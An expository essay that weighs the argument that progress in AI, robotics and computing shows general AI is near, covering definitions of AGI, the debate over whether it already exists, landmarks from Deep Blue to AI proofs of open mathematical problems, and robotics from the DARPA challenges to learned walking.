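# Progress in AI, robotics and computing as evidence that general AI is near

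## The argument that progress shows general AI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as capable people. Narrow AI handles only one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Many researchers, forecasters and company leaders think that general AI is close and that superintelligence may follow it, and they commonly infer this from recent achievements in AI.

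Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and add that the field still has no clear framework for measuring its progress.

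### The technology in brief

Most of the recent achievements come from neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in successive layers. Large networks have billions of parameters. To train a network, a program inputs an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a large amount of data.

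A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, and the training program makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning that ended in the correct answer. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own to finish a task, using tools such as a web browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

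### The premises

The inference from progress is inductive: its premises, if true, would make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

(1) Machines have done, at a rising pace, things that used to need human intelligence.

(2) These successes are steps towards general ability, not isolated skills.

(3) The causes of these successes will continue to operate for years.

(4) At that pace AI will soon cover the remaining distance.

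Therefore general AI is near.

Those who expect superintelligence to follow add a further premise:

(5) AI that can do AI research would soon lead to superintelligence.

A separate argument reaches the same conclusion from expert opinion:

(6) People who know the field well expect general AI soon, and their judgement is good evidence.

Few people dispute premise (1). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, lists recent feats of AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

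Such a list is evidence about general AI only if premise (2) holds, and Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example in *Universal Intelligence* of how it can fail. They point out that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Building a hundred more machines like Deep Blue would strengthen premise (1) without bringing general AI any closer.

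Premise (3) concerns causes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Together these multiply what they call effective compute roughly 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Even if that growth continues, premise (4) does not follow from it, because compute is an input. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold annual growth yields one step a year, and the date of general AI depends on how many steps remain. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider both cases, and anything between them, possible.

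Premise (5) relies on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which helps to produce better AI, which speeds up the research again. This could happen even if premise (4) were false, since AI might master AI research while remaining poor at other work. It also might not happen even after general AI arrived, for instance if a shortage of computers delayed experiments. Much depends on how superintelligence is defined. Genewein and colleagues require a system that, in perhaps a tenth of the time, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo does not qualify, because its superhuman skill is limited to the board game Go.

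Premise (6) is less independent of the others than it looks. If an expert expects general AI soon because of premises (1) to (4), that opinion adds little evidence for someone who has already weighed those premises. The opinion adds more when the expert knows something that outsiders do not, such as how unreleased models perform. But the experts with the most inside knowledge often have a stake in the answer. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that OpenAI continues to raise capital on the promise of AGI while its chief executive publicly questions whether the term is useful.

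### Definitions of general AI

Premise (4) speaks of a remaining distance, and a distance needs an endpoint. The most abstract candidate comes from Legg and Hutter, for whom intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. Their formula gives an agent π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

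Each μ is an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight in the sum. Deep Blue would have a high V for chess and a low V almost everywhere else, so it would score below a crude program that only records which actions have brought rewards. The definition captures generality well, but it is of little help in predicting when general AI will arrive, because no procedure can calculate K exactly and the scale has no mark for human level.

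OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review nine definitions of AGI in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. They say the charter's definition provides a usable measure, but object that some abilities have no clear market value and that the wording seems to require deployment, although law or custom might prevent a capable system from being deployed.

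In their own scheme, Morris and colleagues grade depth and breadth of ability separately. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the skill in question, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the two levels above that as the 99th percentile and better than every human. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must reach the median on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks do not count, and demonstrating the ability is enough. Morris and colleagues think this level fits most earlier notions of AGI, and they place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals one level below Competent, as "Emerging AGI".

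Surveys of AI researchers have defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently over time. In the 2023 survey, as Aguilera Briones reports, it meant unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the term to mean something easier, machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition is given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND.

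The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the most detailed test, that of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of scientists, industry figures, economists and skilled forecasters. To pass, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

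| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks | Cost or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None; an absolute score | All computable environments, with simpler ones counting more | No condition |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not further specified | Most economically valuable work | Deployment arguably implied |
| Competent AGI | Median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning | No condition |
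| HLMI (2023 wording) | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than the workers |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times human cost |

A system could pass some of these tests long before others. For example, software that did excellent office work but could not repair a pipe might satisfy the panel, yet it would still fall short of HLMI.

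### What "near" means

The meaning of "near" varies almost as much. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that leaders of frontier laboratories were naming dates one to four years away. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models that project computing power centered on the 2030s, and the median answer for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 2047. Genewein and colleagues write "perhaps within the next decade or less". The inductive argument can support only the shorter of these spans, because premise (3) projects present trends over at most a decade. Someone who expects general AI in 2047 must rely on other grounds, such as research breakthroughs that have yet to happen.

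Forecasters also predict dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Electricity reached American factories two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the gap for AI may be much shorter. Premises (1) to (4) are about when the capability first appears and don't establish when wide deployment or measurable effects would follow.

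### The claim that general AI already exists

Some researchers argue that general AI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current large language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They say general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. In their view, it does not require a humanlike way of working, or perfection or mastery of everything, which no individual person has.

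Chen and colleagues weigh the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson describes in a University of California article. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the level of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text exchange. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They find that the models reach the first two tiers, and they note that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

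*Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a person can have general intelligence without being able to do most of what other capable people do. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noticed a related shift. Chen and colleagues take humans as the measure when they start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans.

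In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a broader reply, arguing that Chen and colleagues mistake success on tests for intelligence. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles a benchmark, and the resulting skill may break down when conditions change even slightly. Similar answers can also come from different processes. In one comparison they cite, people and language models often agreed on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin, the models tended to answer confidently while people tended to withhold judgement. They also argue that current systems fall short of the original idea of AGI, which they trace to Legg and Hutter among others, because these systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to frame and correct their work.

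Legg and Hutter's definition supports both sides. It places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so an unfamiliar process cannot disqualify a system unless it leads to failures. Later results have also weakened the reply's claim that AI's success in mathematics comes largely from recombining known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. Genewein and colleagues list, for example, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Such proofs do not answer the reply's stronger objection, about reliability, which is an empirical matter.

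Whether current systems count as AGI depends partly on the definition. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under several definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only where performance on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, the ten-domain psychological test of Hendrycks and colleagues, and François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but anyone can repeat the exercise with a newer system.

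Chen and colleagues judged that the language models available at the start of 2026 already had general intelligence. By their standard, a leading model of December 2026 working as an agent with ordinary software tools has it too, since it is more capable.

Current models probably do not yet meet the Competent AGI definition. Genewein and colleagues, who define AGI as that level, describe these models as superhuman in many respects but not general enough. Their judgement is hard to check, because Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Until those gaps are filled, nobody can establish whether a model reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks.

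Under the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition, the answer is no. A system fails if it falls short in even one mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody has published results that cover them all. The panel's forecasting question also depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Anyone who asserts premise (4) therefore has to say which definition they mean, because by Chen and colleagues' standard general AI already exists, and nobody has yet measured how far the best models are from meeting the panel's.

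## Achievements in software, from chess to open mathematical problems

The usual evidence for premise (1), about the rising pace of machine achievements, is a list of landmarks that starts with chess in 1997 and currently ends with research mathematics. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to grouping such achievements together because, she argues, the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. She is largely right about the early landmarks. The program that won at chess in 1997 and the one that won a television quiz in 2011 came from the same company but had little else in common. Her objection is weaker for the years since 2020, because large language models account for most of the new landmarks.

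### Systems built for a single task

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It searched through its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, typically about a dozen half-moves deep and much deeper where one side had few choices. It scored each final position, then worked backwards on the assumption that each player would choose their best move. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined 100 to 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips. The score combined about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file or the pawns in front of a king, and the team set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. The chips and the scoring were of no use outside chess.

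Watson, also from IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Watson analyzed each clue, searched about 200 million stored pages for possible answers, and ran many programs to score the evidence for each one. One might check whether a candidate was the right type of thing, such as a city, while another compared dates. A statistical model fitted to old *Jeopardy!* questions combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson buzzed only when it was high enough. About twenty researchers had spent several years writing and tuning the parts. IBM then tried to move the technology into medicine, with little success. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a system to advise cancer doctors and shelved it before any patient benefited.

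*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet (2012), a network that learned to recognize objects without hand-written rules about what they look like. It learned from more than a million photographs in ImageNet, a large collection labeled by people. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories an image belonged to. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The network had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Its first layer learned to respond to edges and patches of color, and later layers to combinations of these. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%, lower than the roughly 5% of a person who had practiced the task.

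More of AlexNet than of Deep Blue or Watson could be reused for other tasks. Researchers could take a trained image network, replace its last layer, and train it further on a much smaller set of pictures, for example of skin lesions. Each new task still needed its own labels and round of training.

### AlphaZero's self-play loop

In the board game Go, a player often has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good scoring function by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an internet Go server. It then had versions of the network play each other and used the results to train another network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo used both networks in a tree search to choose its moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players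 of his generation, by four games to one.

AlphaZero (2017) dispensed with the human games. People gave it the rules, a format for representing the board and a few numerical settings. It starts with a neural network whose parameters are random. For any position the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a single number v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training then repeats these steps:

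1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every position s on the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high probability and few visits.

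2. The program picks its actual move according to how often the simulations chose each one. It stores those proportions, π, as a record of what the search preferred.

3. When the game ends, the program attaches the result z (−1, 0 or +1) to every position in it.

4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the following quantity smaller, and the improved network plays the next games:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

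The left-hand part shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the right-hand part shrinks as its move probabilities p get closer to those produced by the search.

The loop works because 800 simulations usually find a better move than the network does alone. As the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better candidate moves and finds even better ones.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of Google's specialized chips. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60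 million. The same program also learned shogi and Go, but it trained a new, randomly initialized network for each one, and the network trained on chess could not play Go. Only the learning method carried over, and it suits problems with exact rules, a clear result and a simulator that can run millions of times.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, uses neural networks to predict the shape into which a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and finding its folded shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold 2 compares the chain with related chains from other organisms. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network refines a table of such relationships between positions, places each amino acid in space, and feeds the result back in to correct it further. In a blind contest that year, its median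 error in the position of the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group.

AlphaFold 2, which can only predict protein structures, relied on a great deal of earlier human work. Experimenters had spent half a century determining the roughly 170,000 structures available for training, and the designers built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

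### From predicting text to solving problems

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and a single training task, which was to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text mostly from the internet. For each token x in the training text, the program adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$-\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This quantity is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. Many skills reduce it. Knowledge of French helps the model predict the text that follows an English sentence and the words "in French", and knowledge of arithmetic helps it predict what follows "48 + 76 =".

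Users could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it or putting a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) on translation, question answering, word puzzles and many other tasks. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got only about 80% of three-digit sums and 10% of five-digit sums right. Specialized systems did better on many of the tasks, but it was new for one trained model to be able to attempt them all.

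GPT-3 was trained to continue text and did not reliably follow instructions. To change this, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. It trained a second network to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make the model produce answers that the second network scored highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same process to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

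Human rankings are expensive, and they reward answers that look right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often test whether an answer is right by comparing it with a known solution or running the code. Reasoning models are trained on such checkable problems to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The first widely used one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

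In that recipe the model makes, say, 16 attempts at one problem. A program gives each attempt i a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then calculates how far each attempt was above or below the average of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, then goes on to another problem. Nobody shows the model how to reason. During training its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, because attempts that did so were correct more often. DeepSeek's experimental model improved from about 16% to over 70% on a hard American school mathematics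 contest.

The formula also shows why this method, unlike AlphaZero, could not start from random parameters. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so A is zero for each attempt and the model learns nothing. In self-play, even two very weak players sometimes produce a winner, which gives them something to learn from. A language model's first occasional successes depend on what it learned by predicting human text, so its reinforcement learning needs a vast amount of human writing that AlphaZero's did not.

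Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, show the shift from specialized AI systems to general models. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with two specialized systems, one of them for geometry only. People translated the problems into a formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told the research organization Epoch AI that practically every frontier model had reached gold on the latest Olympiad.

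### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians ran an early large trial on problems that, unlike Olympiad problems, had no known solutions. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, a scoring program grades them, and the model then modifies the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the team, thought a specialist might have obtained any one of the improvements.

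In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the result as a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

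In July Anthropic's model Fable helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that map each point of a space to another point. It states that if such a function stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, some polynomial function reverses it. A mathematician can check a counterexample just by calculating the stretching factor and finding two points that land on the same spot. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the July counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures that were settled within days of each other late that month, one of them 153 years old.

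On August 1 OpenAI published ten further results, each on a problem with no major progress for at least ten years. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model failed to solve. Without that number, ten successes might mean that the model was very good or that it had tried many problems. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

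On October 6 OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems that specialists had failed to solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 such problems, which gives a success rate of about 9%, counting partial solutions. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. The paper very roughly estimates the compute cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

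The October results included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for a range of optimization problems, even finding an answer slightly closer to the best one than current methods guarantee is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. This would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows zeros to lie off this line, provided that they stay at least some fixed distance away from the line where the real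 part is 1.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic, so a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the author. However, the code could still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with a standard statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. The two matched, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and the communities certified it within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann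 Hypothesis*, ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The proof also covers a generalization of the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

Four days later OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies it by less than five. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Maier notes in another article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, that many researchers had expected it to be 2. The proof rules this out by showing that no method can do better than 9/4.

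On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator turns each vector in a space into another, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a nontrivial invariant subspace. The paper constructs an operator that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checkers.

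### The change of pace

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. To measure the change, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

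An older estimate gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, although the way people remember conjectures may distort the figure. At that rate, mathematicians would settle roughly two problems from a list of 100 every three years. By djbinder's figures, the recent rate is at least 70 times the average for 1992 to 2025. The surge can't last on this list, which would run out within two years, and some of it may come from problems that all became solvable at once when the models reached a certain level of ability.

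Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in the October release. These figures are evidence against discounting the number of AI results on the grounds that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

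### What people contributed

The human contribution varied widely and was large for the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. According to Alpöge's own account, as summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model could have done alone.

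For less famous problems, a user may need to contribute almost nothing. Anderson (2026) describes the method with some bitterness in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. The user needs no idea for a solution and only has to choose an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, paste it into a leading model with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two.

People also contributed to AI's recent results in mathematics. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement that humans used the same model to help turn the arguments for the ten August results into manuscripts. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Quanta Magazine connects this proof with a 2013 simulation in which Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a way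 that a related set of equations might fail. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been exchanging rumors about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

People have also done most of the work of explaining the proofs so far. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright.

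### The objection that the results are less novel than advertised

Gebru and Bender (2026) objected in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published on September 22, before the October release. They argue that AI companies boasted over the summer of security feats and mathematical breakthroughs, and that the press repeated the boasts in language that made software sound like an early form of general AI. When specialists looked more closely, the mathematics was less novel than it had seemed.

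In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* announced that Claude, while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company acknowledged that the model had drawn on decades of research by mathematicians. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge and Claude had proved the hypothesis little more than three months later.

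The October results are a better test, because experts in each field examined them and had no stake in OpenAI's success. Their comments partly support the objection. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof introduced no new concepts. It relied in part on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". But mathematicians had long expected any proof to need new concepts, so it was a discovery that existing ones were enough. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the result as "complete science fiction".

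Roman Sauer's reaction in the same collection shows that a proof can reuse known techniques and still be original. His favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said that mathematicians tend to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. Most human proofs would also fail to count as novel if such reuse were disqualifying.

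In at least one case the method also looks new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" that resembles neither of the two standard constructions. She also found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

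The results since September refute the objection as a general claim about AI's mathematics. They include answers that specialists had sought for decades and, for matrix multiplication, an answer that many of them did not expect. A narrower version is still defensible, namely that most of the proofs whose methods people have so far understood combine existing ideas in unexpected ways and do not found new theories. The other proofs are hard to judge. Torres reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, but mathematicians may need years to establish which of its ideas are new.

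Gebru and Bender's complaint about publicity has held up better. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against a Caltech event for which Anthropic and OpenAI supplied $2 million in AI credits, accuses the companies of treating mathematics as advertising and leaving unpaid mathematicians to verify and explain the results. Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts and revised 14 within a day of the October release. Lean does much of the verification when a result has a complete formal proof, as 42% of the October results did, but it does not explain the proofs.

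## Robots and self-driving cars

A computer can test a chess move or a line of a proof almost instantly, with little harm if it fails, but a robot has to make each attempt in real time, and its mistakes can break things or hurt people. Premise (1), about the rising pace of machine achievements, holds for the physical world too, but for most of the past two decades progress there was much slower than in software.

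### The DARPA challenges

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for the vehicle that could drive itself fastest along a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went farthest, but it got stuck after about seven miles, and nobody won the prize. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Stanley's laser scanners found flat ground close to the car, and its software used those areas to learn to recognize drivable ground in camera images, which covered terrain much farther ahead.

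The 2007 challenge took place on the streets of a disused air force base. The vehicles had to obey traffic rules, park and cross junctions among other moving cars, although there were no pedestrians. Six of the eleven vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won.

Robots with legs and hands were further behind. In the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, 23 robots each had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and do one surprise task. Human operators guided them over a deliberately unreliable connection. Three robots completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, took under 45 minutes, partly because it could kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking. Many of the others fell, some while opening the door or stepping out of the car, and only one got up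 by itself.

### Learning to walk in simulation

Most walking robots of 2015 calculated their steps from a hand-written model of the body and the ground, and they fell when their feet met the ground differently than the model predicted. Engineers have since had more success with reinforcement learning in simulation, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. A program simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once. It rewards each copy for moving in the commanded direction, penalizes it for falling, and gradually adjusts a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint movements.

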